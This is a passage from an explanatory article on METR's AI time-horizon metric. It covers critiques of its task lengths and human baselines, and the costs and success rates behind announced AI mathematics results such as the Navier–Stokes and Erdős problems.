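The slope can be reliable even if the individual horizons aren't, because an error of a given size changes the slope less when the range is long. METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. Suppose horizons had risen across that whole range, but METR had overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest. The latest model's horizon would be twice its true value. But horizons would still have doubled about 12 times, so the true doubling time would be only about 8% longer than METR's estimate.

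The same mistake distorts the measured doubling time much more over a short period. If horizons appear to grow tenfold in a year but really grow fivefold, the true doubling time is about 43% longer than the measured one. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that a consistent error in the estimated lengths of the longer tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a later reanalysis by the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026), supports Kwa's distinction. It recalculated the horizons and their doubling time, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR's stronger participants took the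 harder tasks, an important bias that could also change the doubling time.

Even an accurate doubling time describes only the kind of work METR tests. Kwa notes that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and operating a computer, partly because models perceive images poorly. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Companies can also train models on almost any task that a program can score. To avoid overstating real-world performance at all, METR would need tasks more realistic than those used in training, and Kwa thinks these would be hard to build.

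He also doesn't think that doubling the horizon doubles the amount of work AI can take over. A model that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so helping it will take longer each time. He doubts that the horizon has a settled meaning for very long tasks. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone on a three-year project who gets the usual feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole project alone. METR's suite, as Kwa described it, had no tasks involving repeated exchanges with a person, so it couldn't distinguish the two.

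METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, again reported both fast growth and limited measurement, and its title ends in "improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that in one of the new tasks that call for judgment, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move towards more creative tests and wasn't surprised that the models were weak on open-ended tasks.

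These results fit a 2025 warning from Second Thoughts that AI may improve faster at some kinds of work than at others, just as solar panels and wind turbines both get cheaper as production grows, but at different rates. Second Thoughts also read METR's original trend as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That conclusion depended partly on the seven-month doubling time and has weakened as METR has raised its estimates of recent growth.

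People who hold this cautious view still disagree about how fast AI is progressing. Lee wrote in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. But Cotra concluded that her own software forecasts had been much too conservative. In January 2026 she had predicted that the leading horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, and within weeks METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already half that. Wide error bars are compatible with growth faster than the trend as well as slower.

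### Objections to the chart

In January 2026, Nathan Witkin published a widely read critique of METR's methods, in which he called the evaluation "a hair's breadth from being totally useless". He argues that we can't use a benchmark to judge whether AI will replace skilled workers unless its tasks resemble their work, success reflects skill rather than memory, and the human times are sound. He thinks METR's suite meets none of these conditions.

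Witkin bases his criticism of the tasks' realism largely on limitations that METR itself acknowledges. He points out that, besides being scored automatically, the tasks involve no other agents and take place in environments that rarely change unless the agent changes them. Few tasks limit resources or punish a single mistake. METR rated its tasks of a minute or longer on 16 such "messiness factors", and in the 2025 data no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

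He also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. About a third of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's original suite and found that 11 of them had public solutions and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Finally, he objects that METR timed too few people, drew most of them from its own professional network, and paid them by the hour.

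The messiness results cast more doubt on the level of the horizons than on their growth. As Second Thoughts notes, METR found fairly consistent results across degrees of messiness, although none of its tasks scored above eight out of 16 for messiness. Memorised answers would exaggerate growth only if newer models had memorised more than older ones. That is possible, but Witkin's count of public tasks doesn't show it.

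Better tasks and more participants would go a long way towards answering Witkin. They wouldn't satisfy Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, which he wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis in spring 2025. Marcus and Davis praise METR's tasks and most of its technical report. Their complaint is that human time is an arbitrary yardstick:

1. How long a task takes a person depends on many things, such as the length of a text, how familiar the subject is, and which tools are available.
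2. These things don't reliably match what makes a task hard for a model. Counting the words in a long passage takes a person a long time, for instance, but ordinary software has done it almost perfectly for decades.
3. So a model's horizon depends on which tasks the testers happen to choose. Marcus and Davis suspect that one reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering tasks would give GPT-4 a horizon of 30 seconds and another would give it 20 minutes.
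4. If the vertical axis is arbitrary, extending the line can't predict what future systems will do.

METR can accept the first step. Its method requires only that longer tasks in the suite are generally harder for models, not that human time captures everything that makes a task hard. This is an empirical claim and may not hold everywhere. Kwa mentions that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of success. Price should roughly track an engineer's hours, and Kwa says he doesn't know why there was no correlation.

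Ramez Naam accepts measuring tasks by how long they take people, and does so in his own estimates. But in November 2026 he argued that benchmark results no longer reflect how well AI does real work, partly because automatic scoring favours tidier tasks than people face in their jobs. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for tasks their own staff give to AI. From these, Naam calculates that models are 80% reliable only on tasks that take people about nine to 16 minutes. That is far below what benchmark-based forecasts suggest, and he finds the gap is widening. He therefore wants forecasters to work from data on actual use.

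Naam calls the models' real-world capabilities impressive, and the data he uses show fast improvement. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take humans two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Naam's argument is about how much the benchmarks overstate that progress. Marcus and Davis reject the axis METR plots it on, and Witkin thinks METR's tasks and human completion times are too poor to show much either way.

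### The questions that divide them

METR doesn't use solve times to calculate its horizon, but they influence how people interpret it. A short solve time may reflect a large computing budget rather than a more capable model. *METR Time Horizons* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's view that recent gains in the horizon came mainly from using more computing while models work on their answers. If he is right, the horizon will grow more slowly once this becomes too expensive.

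The next disagreement is over whether human time is a good measure of difficulty. Kwa's argument depends on it working on average across a wide range of tasks, while Marcus and Davis doubt that it works at all. Who is right depends on how well human times predict which tasks models fail, and on whether experts' estimates are good enough for long tasks that METR hasn't timed.

Even if longer tasks are harder, each doubling of the horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three minutes to 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart, so a straight line on the chart could hide a change in the rate of progress.

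Growth in other fields bears on whether the chart measures general capability. METR's follow-up work found similar exponential trends outside software, though the horizons differed widely. If mathematics and cybersecurity improve at the same pace, that supports the extrapolators. But both fields offer many problems that a program can check, so their agreement would be weaker evidence about work where nobody can quickly tell whether the result is good.

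Naam and Witkin expect success on tidy, automatically scored tasks to carry over poorly to real work. Kwa expects such tasks to overstate real-world ability to some extent but hasn't measured how much, and he says that converting horizons into research speed would require detailed records of how people use AI. A widening gap between test results and real work would be a much bigger problem for the extrapolators than a large but constant one, which they can accept because at a doubling time of four months even a hundredfold gap delays a given level of ability by little more than two years.

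Finally, they disagree about whether the trend will continue. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, since an AGI would have no limit on the length of task it could do. The data provide little evidence about when or how sharply this would happen. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing the single number that controls this speedup can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

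## What a model's own solve time and computing bill show

Announcements that a model has solved a hard problem often give the model's solve time but no human time for comparison. A short solve time can reflect a large computing budget or the developer's choice to report only the fastest of many runs.

### Olympiad problems and the Bun port

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, has two sessions of four and a half hours, each with three problems. Google DeepMind's 2024 system took up to three days on a single problem. A year later the company's model kept to the contestants' time limit, and AI solved five of the six problems, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. In 2026 companies claimed perfect scores.

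Going from three days to four and a half hours is a sixteenfold reduction, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how much computing each system used.

A software example from July 2026 has the same difficulty. Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript toolkit Bun, reported that one engineer and about 50 agent workflows ported 535,496 lines in 11 days. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person could write. But a port starts from a working program that shows what the new code has to do, so it is easier than writing as many lines from scratch. METR (2026) also warns that the amount of code people produce is hard to convert into research productivity. The 11-day figure would be easier to interpret with the engineer's own hours and an estimate of how long a team would have needed.

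### The 87-year-old problem

Rodriguez wrote in late 2026 that AI had helped settle a mathematical problem after 87 years. She didn't name it, but it is probably the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller stated in its general form in 1939. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in July 2026 a counterexample he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5.

The conjecture concerns functions built from polynomials that move points around in space. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches or flattens space near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, Keller's conjecture was that another polynomial function can always move the points back, as SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* explains. Writing *u* for 1 + *xy*, Alpöge's function is:

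F(*x*, *y*, *z*) = ( *u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(3*u* + 1),  *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(3*u* + 1),  *x*(2 − 3*xy* − *x*²*z*) )

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Checking this takes a few minutes of arithmetic. Terence Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman were among the mathematicians who confirmed the result, according to NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026). The two-dimensional version of the conjecture is still open.

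Much less is known about the run. NDTV reports that Alpöge gave Fable the problem during the football World Cup final, while CzechCrunch's *Další důkaz, jak AI překonává lidský mozek* (2026) reports that he worked on it all weekend. His short social media post announcing the result didn't include the prompts, the cost or the number of failed attempts. CzechCrunch quotes Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, who didn't know what instructions Fable had received. Saha thought some human insight must have been involved, because searching every possibility wouldn't have worked.

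The counterexample is correct no matter how Alpöge found it. But without those details, nobody can tell how often Fable would succeed on a problem like this, or how much of the search Alpöge did himself.

### 88 hours on Navier–Stokes

OpenAI has published more about its largest mathematical result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems asks whether their solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that agents running an unreleased model had found a solution that stops being smooth, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported. In it, a smooth outside force pushes on the fluid. The Clay Institute's wording allows such a force, but the better-known question about fluids without one remains open, as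 Abid Ali Awan (2026) points out in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*

OpenAI gives the solve time as about 88 hours from the launch of the first agents. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours writing and checking the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. About 10,000 agents worked at once. Running that many for all 88 hours would have taken 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of machine time, but the real total is lower because OpenAI added agents as it went. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the related Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction. Because of their result, OpenAI moved agents over from other problems.

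OpenAI said only that the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI also reported that its agents produced about 130 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion across all the problems they tried. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million, though the unreleased model may cost more or less to run than Astra.

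More than half of the tokens therefore went to other problems. OpenAI had tried all six open Millennium problems and a few others. It solved one, Navier–Stokes, but it took agents off the other five once that problem looked promising, so those five never got a full trial.

OpenAI's staff also steered the run. They divided the agents into groups, used the company's coding agent Codex to combine the best findings, and passed these on to the groups in new prompts. They had started the effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that the rumours turned out to be about work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had found a breakdown in the Euler equations with an outside force.

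Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted the pair's method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said the model had solved the Euler problem by a quite different method, but according to Scientific American, the final Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI later said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months couldn't have influenced its system, including through training. Even so, the rumours suggested that somebody had found a way to approach the problem, which is useful to know before committing 10,000 agents to it.

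Lean had checked the proof by the time of the announcement, but mathematicians outside the company had yet to review it, TechSpot reported.

A system from Peking University solved a decade-old problem in about 80 hours, almost without human help, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli yapay zeka, insan müdahalesi olmadan on yıllık bir matematik problemini çözdü*. That is within 10% of OpenAI's solve time, but the similarity doesn't mean that the two problems are about equally hard or the two systems about equally good.

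### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it described as "a selection of ten results". The company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each, at the prices of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026), writing under the same title, noted that OpenAI did not report how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without getting a result.

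In October OpenAI released over 700 more proofs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), many came with Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. But a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted this about the August results, none of which had been peer reviewed at the time.

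Lean also doesn't check whether a proof is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI executive, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had only found solutions already in the literature, and Weil deleted the post, as The Indian Express' *AI solved an 80-year maths problem. Here’s why this matters beyond mathematics* reports. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website erdosproblems.com, called the claim a "dramatic misrepresentation".

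Results without a Lean version need experts to check them. Bloom was one of nine mathematicians who verified OpenAI's May 2026 disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be the same distance apart. That proof took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a deep theorem that the prose version could cite. Refereeing hundreds of manuscripts at once is a lot of work, and for some of them writing a Lean version may be no easier.

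### Success rate and cost on 68 Erdős problems

In a 2026 lecture, Terence Tao complained that most of the evidence about AI in research mathematics didn't come from controlled experiments. Developers announce successes but not failures. They often leave out the number of attempts and the cost, and it is unclear how much people helped or how much of a solution was already in the literature. With *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) set out to fix most of these problems.

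Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems then open. He chose ones whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, no human help and no internet access. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. The Lean requirement may understate mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument but use up the $300 before formalising it.

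A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra disproved problem 74, on graphs, in 15 hours for $218, and proved problem 126, on the prime factors of sums, in 16 hours for $247.

Two out of 68 is a success rate of 3%. If every failed attempt had stopped at $300, the whole run would have cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. An announcement that mentioned only the two successes could truthfully have given an average cost of $233, about 1/43 of that amount.

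The true success rate is also uncertain. If the 68 conjectures were a random sample of problems this hard, two successes would be consistent with any rate from about 0.4% to 10%. The cost per solution could then be anywhere from about $3,000 at the highest rate to more than $80,000 at the lowest.

The failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each, rather than stopping at $300, because the researchers calculated spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, which turned out to be about twice as high. During this run Astra also disproved problem 1, Erdős's oldest, for $405, but the researchers left that out of the score. They later made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which added problems 548 and 571.

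| What is counted | Solved | Spending | Cost per problem solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two successful attempts only | 2 | $465 | $233 |
| The benchmark run with a $300 limit | 2 of 68 | About $20,000 | About $10,000 |
| The same run at what it really spent | 3 of 68 | About $37,000 | About $12,000 |
| All attempts, including the later ones | 5 of 68 | Over $220,000 | Over $44,000 |

The last figure is high partly because the researchers kept paying for attempts at problems Astra had already solved. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. It failed in all 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved problems. Problems 1, 548 and 571 were the only ones with mixed results.

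The successful runs on problem 74 took between five and 19 hours and cost between $47 and $271. The same model's solve time on the same problem can therefore vary nearly fourfold between runs, although the set-up also differed. A developer that ran Astra six times and published the best run would report five hours and $47.

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, many of them by OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That is a quarter of the list, but it can't be compared as a score with Astra's 3% from two months earlier, because the 17 include any problem solved by anyone, at any cost and after any number of attempts.

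### What one success can tell us

Suppose a model solves 3% of the hard problems it tries, and its developer runs it on 100. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. A model that solves 30% is almost certain to produce one. Both developers will probably have a solved problem to announce, so readers can hardly tell from the announcement whether a model solves 3% of such problems or 30%.

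Fitting METR's success curve requires failures for the same reason. If every recorded attempt is a pass, the best-fitting curve never falls to 50% and the estimated horizon is infinite. The fit also requires measured human times, and an announced proof of an open problem provides neither a human time nor any failures.

One success proves that the success rate isn't zero. That can be enough in mathematics, because a theorem needs only one correct proof, but someone who wants an agent to repair software every night needs to know the rate.

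Some developers do publish how many problems they tried. Google DeepMind ran an agent on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had written in Lean by then, and it resolved nine, or 2.5%. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine belong to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved. The rate is close to Astra's 3%, but a success rate means little unless you know how the problems were chosen. DeepMind's set was whatever volunteers had happened to formalise, while Bloom chose his for difficulty.

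OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) covers all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge based on researchers' unpublished results. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and had thirty experts grade the answers. Seven of the ten problems got at least one passing grade, so no single system passed on more than seven.

### Is the growth bought with computing?

Toby Ord, who attributes much of the recent growth in METR's horizons to computing, compares the growth in the length of tasks agents can do with the growth in the cost of running them. If both triple each year, an agent still costs the same fraction of a person's pay. If costs grow faster, agents become less competitive every year, and part of the progress on METR's chart comes from higher spending.

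Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replies that this hasn't happened. It estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the models have improved. It says bills have risen because the tasks have become longer.

At $150 an hour, a 40-hour task costs $6,000 in human labour, and 3% of that is $180. If the $180 pays for one attempt and half of the attempts fail, each success costs $360 plus the cost of finding out which attempts worked, which is still cheap compared with human labour. If the share were to start doubling every year, it would take about five years to rise from 3% to the full human cost, so Ord's trend would have to last several years before it made agents uneconomic at that length of task.

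I think Ord and Redwood are partly answering different questions.

If a model's run costs a constant 3% of what a person would cost, a task ten times as long still costs about ten times as much to run. Longer horizons do cost more, but Redwood argues that the cost of a person grows just as fast. Neither argument shows how long today's horizons would be if developers had kept to the same budget.

FrontierMath Erdős gives a small test of that. Four models failed on problems 74 and 126 with $300 for each attempt. Astra solved both in all ten attempts for at most $271 each, although its tokens cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Its success on these two problems therefore came from being a better model, not from a bigger budget. Problems 1, 548 and 571 are less clear, because every success on them cost more than $300 and the other models never had that much to spend.

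### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed a measure, the expenditure horizon, that compares people and agents in dollars. It is the budget at which an agent achieves the same improvement as a person with the same money. The agent is better value on smaller budgets, and the person is better value on larger ones.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

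To estimate the cost of the human work, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their improvements. The six took about 140 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every improvement, corrected its estimates using the interviews, and settled on about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500.

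Contributors spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. The estimate includes that time, unlike the price of a single announced proof, but it excludes the time of people who tried and never set a record. METR (2026) had warned in an earlier analysis that failed ideas don't appear in the speedrun's history.

Six models then worked on the March 2026 version for up to five days each, with a budget of about $10,000 for model use and graphics processors. METR re-ran the models' claimed improvements more than 40 times, because training times vary by chance. The re-runs showed no improvement from GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

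Claude Opus 4.8 did best. Its horizon was $3,300, the amount a person would need for a speed-up of about 1.3%. Spending the rest of its $10,000 budget raised the speed-up only to about 1.5%, which would cost about $3,750 in human labour. The full run therefore cost more than twice as much as a person would have. The contest's maintainer would also have accepted only about 60% of the agent's speed-up, because some of the changes were too closely fitted to the exact target.

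These figures depend heavily on the assumed price of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Changing the assumption by a factor of 10 changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. METR calls the human estimate highly uncertain, so the dollar values are rough even for this one contest.

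An agent that beats a person at $1,000 can't double its gain by running twice. According to METR, this is because agents find a limited set of easy improvements, and a second run mostly finds the same ones. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them different combinations of a few settings.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 levelled off early as spending rose, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept finding improvements into the thousands of dollars. This makes the effects of a better model and a bigger budget hard to separate, because part of a newer model's advantage is that it can do more with extra money.

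Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better harness would make them much cheaper without raising the maximum speed-up by much. METR tested agents working alone, so the results don't show how much agents help a researcher. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that METR also didn't test several newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

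### What developers would have to publish

When a developer reports a single solved problem, the most useful addition would be a list, made before the runs began, of everything the developer would try. Readers could then calculate a success rate and a cost per solution from the number of attempts and the total spending, both including failures. The prompts and a record of when staff stepped in would show how much the model did alone. Epoch AI published all of this for its own benchmark, along with the code, and the run cost well under a hundredth of what OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort did.

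To settle the dispute over computing, developers would have to run old and new models on the same tasks at several fixed budgets. METR's post cites the AI researcher Noam Brown, who has called for benchmarks to report how performance changes with budget. If a new model succeeds more often than the old one at every budget, its longer horizon reflects a real improvement. If the old model catches up with ten times the budget, most of the improvement came from spending more on computing.

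## Whether human working time is a sound measure of difficulty

Testing at fixed budgets would make models easier to compare with one another, but METR's horizon also compares them with people, so it can only be as reliable as the human times. Task length can represent difficulty only if longer tasks are harder for models on average. Errors in the lengths must also not differ systematically between short and long tasks, because that would stretch or compress the scale on which METR measures growth.

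### Task length and model success

Kwa and colleagues tested the link between task length and success on TH1 by comparing each task's success rate, averaged over all their models, with the logarithm of the human time. Human time accounted for 83% of the variation in these averages, a correlation of magnitude 0.91. The correlation between two models' results on the same tasks averaged only 0.73. How long people take on a task therefore seems to be a better predictor of whether a model will pass it than how another model did.

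That comparison somewhat overstates how well human time measures difficulty. An average over many models contains less chance variation than one model's results, so almost any measure will correlate better with the average. The huge range of task lengths also raises the correlation, since any sensible measure would rate rewriting a trading program as harder than picking a file name. Fithian also found that human time predicts difficulty for AI well overall, but poorly for tasks that take between about two and 30 minutes.

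Task length also misses much of what makes a task hard for models. Kwa and colleagues subtracted the success rate predicted by length from each model's actual success rate on each task and found that the differences had an average correlation of 0.40 between models. The models tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, so something besides length affects how hard those tasks are for them.

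Some of the time people spend on a task doesn't reflect its difficulty. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves how to do things like forward a network port, which a model may have memorised. These findings give Marcus and Davis's objection some support, but human time still predicts success well across METR's whole suite.

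### Few timings and many estimates

The task lengths are uncertain. According to Fithian, people typically made about four attempts at each task in TH1.1, and experts estimated the lengths of 29% of the 228 tasks (about 66) because METR had no usable timings for them. In TH1, only 21 tasks (about 12%) relied on estimates.

In January 2026, METR had only estimates for the lengths of 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (84%), compared with about a fifth of the shorter tasks. Whether a model's horizon is eight hours or 16 therefore depends mostly on estimated task lengths.

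METR's researchers based their TH1 estimates partly on timings for similar tasks. Such estimates can distort a trend, as Kwa and colleagues found with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software. Its annotators had estimated how long an engineer would take to fix each problem. When METR timed its own contractors, it found that the annotators had underestimated the times for the easiest tasks by more than those for the harder ones.

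This kind of error makes weak models' horizons look too short, so growth looks faster than it is. Using the annotators' estimates, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own suite. They think the estimates explain the difference.

TH2 relies on experts' estimates for its longest tasks. Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimation and human baselines in an appendix, but press reports don't explain how the experts reached their figures. Comparing a new task with similar timed ones, as METR did for TH1, is unlikely to help much for tasks this long, because METR had so few timed tasks above eight hours.

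If the experts estimated the longest tasks at twice their true length, a horizon of 40 hours would really be about 20. The reported doubling time is 3.6 months, so the error would make models look about that much further ahead than they are. It could also make growth look faster than it is, as Cunningham warned.

### Counting only successful attempts

Even the measured times are biased, because METR counts only the successful attempts. People failed in 37% or 49% of attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, depending on which of the paper's two totals you use.

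In the earlier example of four people attempting a task, METR ignored the one who gave up after ten hours and rated the task at about two and a half hours. If that person had finished after 20 hours, the geometric mean of all four times would be 4.2 hours, about two-thirds longer.

In his January 2026 post for METR, Kwa accepts that counting a failed attempt as evidence of a longer task would raise the task lengths. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28 to 47%, so METR's choice to leave them out probably understates what models can do. METR's use of the geometric mean also lowers the task lengths. The ordinary average would be about 25% higher, but it predicts models' success less well.

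METR left out failed attempts partly because many didn't seem relevant to models. Some contractors lacked the expertise for a particular task. Others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. METR's payment scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or abandon a hard task so they could move on to one where they expected to earn more.

If METR scores its contractors the way it scores a model, counting every failure, their 50% horizon is about 1.5 hours. METR paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task, and Kwa and colleagues had expected a horizon of around eight hours. OpenAI's o3 reached a horizon of 94 minutes in 2025, and GPT-5 passed two hours.

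That doesn't make o3 or GPT-5 better at software than professionals. Someone who quits after 40 minutes because another task pays better might have been able to finish. An engineer repairing a fault for an employer usually can't abandon it, and can ask a colleague for help or try again the next day.

The 1.5-hour figure also depends on how long people are willing to keep trying. Suppose one person finishes a task in two hours and two others give up after 30 minutes. METR would record a two-hour task on which people succeed a third of the time. If the other two had kept going and finished in six hours each, METR would record a task of just over four hours on which everyone succeeds. The contractors are equally skilled in both cases, but their measured horizon would be much longer in the second.

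On tasks that take humans about an hour and a half, o3 passed roughly as often as METR's contractors did under those terms of pay.

### Newcomers and maintainers

To see how much it matters that METR's contractors don't know the code beforehand, Kwa and colleagues took five real issues from one of METR's code repositories and split one into two, making six tasks. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took, then asked contractors to attempt the same tasks. They got times from both groups for four tasks, and also ran OpenAI's o1 on those four. Maintainers graded every solution from 0 to 1, where 1 meant they could accept it unchanged.

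| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Difference | Contractor's score | o1's average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | About 5.5 | 93 min | 0.25 | 0 |
| 9-2 | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1 | 0.85 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min | 0.75 | 0 |

The contractors took about 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The lowest ratio would probably have been higher if that contractor had produced a solution METR could use without changes.

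o1 had a time horizon of about 39 minutes, so it should usually have completed a five-minute task. It did well on two of the five-minute issues but failed all eight attempts at issue 11, which had taken a contractor an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the models did worse than expected from the maintainers' times, but about as well as the contractors' times would predict.

You can convert a horizon from newcomers' time to maintainers' time by dividing it by the ratio between the two. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes on TH1.1 then becomes 18 to 64 minutes. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, models would reach any given horizon 10 to 18 months later if it is measured in maintainers' time rather than newcomers' time.

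Division may be the wrong correction, though. The ratios in the table vary more than threefold, while the differences all lie between 64 and 93 minutes. You'd expect this pattern if a newcomer needs an hour or more to become familiar with the code and then works at nearly a maintainer's pace. Subtracting a difference of that size from Opus 4.5's horizon leaves about four hours, many times the lowest figure that division gives.

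Four issues are too few to show which correction is right, and a project lasting weeks may need far more background than a small repair. The gap should be smaller on METR's benchmark tasks, because METR designs them to need little background.

On the other hand, Kwa and colleagues think their contractors are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the measured times too short for engineers in general. Kwa adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still.

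### Recruitment and pay

Witkin considers the human times the most serious weakness of METR's method. For the full HCAST collection, 140 people made 563 attempts, or about four per person. The horizon paper used 286 successful attempts for 97 HCAST tasks, which Witkin calculates is about three per task. He argues that you can't generalise from three people, recruited mainly through METR employees' networks, to all software engineers.

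He also objects that METR paid people $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly. METR did offer a bonus for succeeding, equal to half a person's hourly rate times the average time people spent on the task, and a further bonus for the fastest person, equal to their full hourly rate times that average.

On a task that takes four hours on average, someone paid $100 an hour would earn $900 by finishing first in three hours: $300 in wages, $200 for succeeding and $400 for speed. Stretching the work to five hours and losing the speed bonus would earn them $700. So the scheme rewards speed if a person has a good chance of being the fastest.

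Someone with no chance of a bonus still earns another $100 for every extra hour, which could encourage slow work, as Witkin fears. But someone who is stuck also has good reason to quit, because they could earn the same hourly rate on the next task, plus a bonus if they completed it. Slow work makes the measured lengths too long, while quitting makes them too short by removing some of the longest times. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

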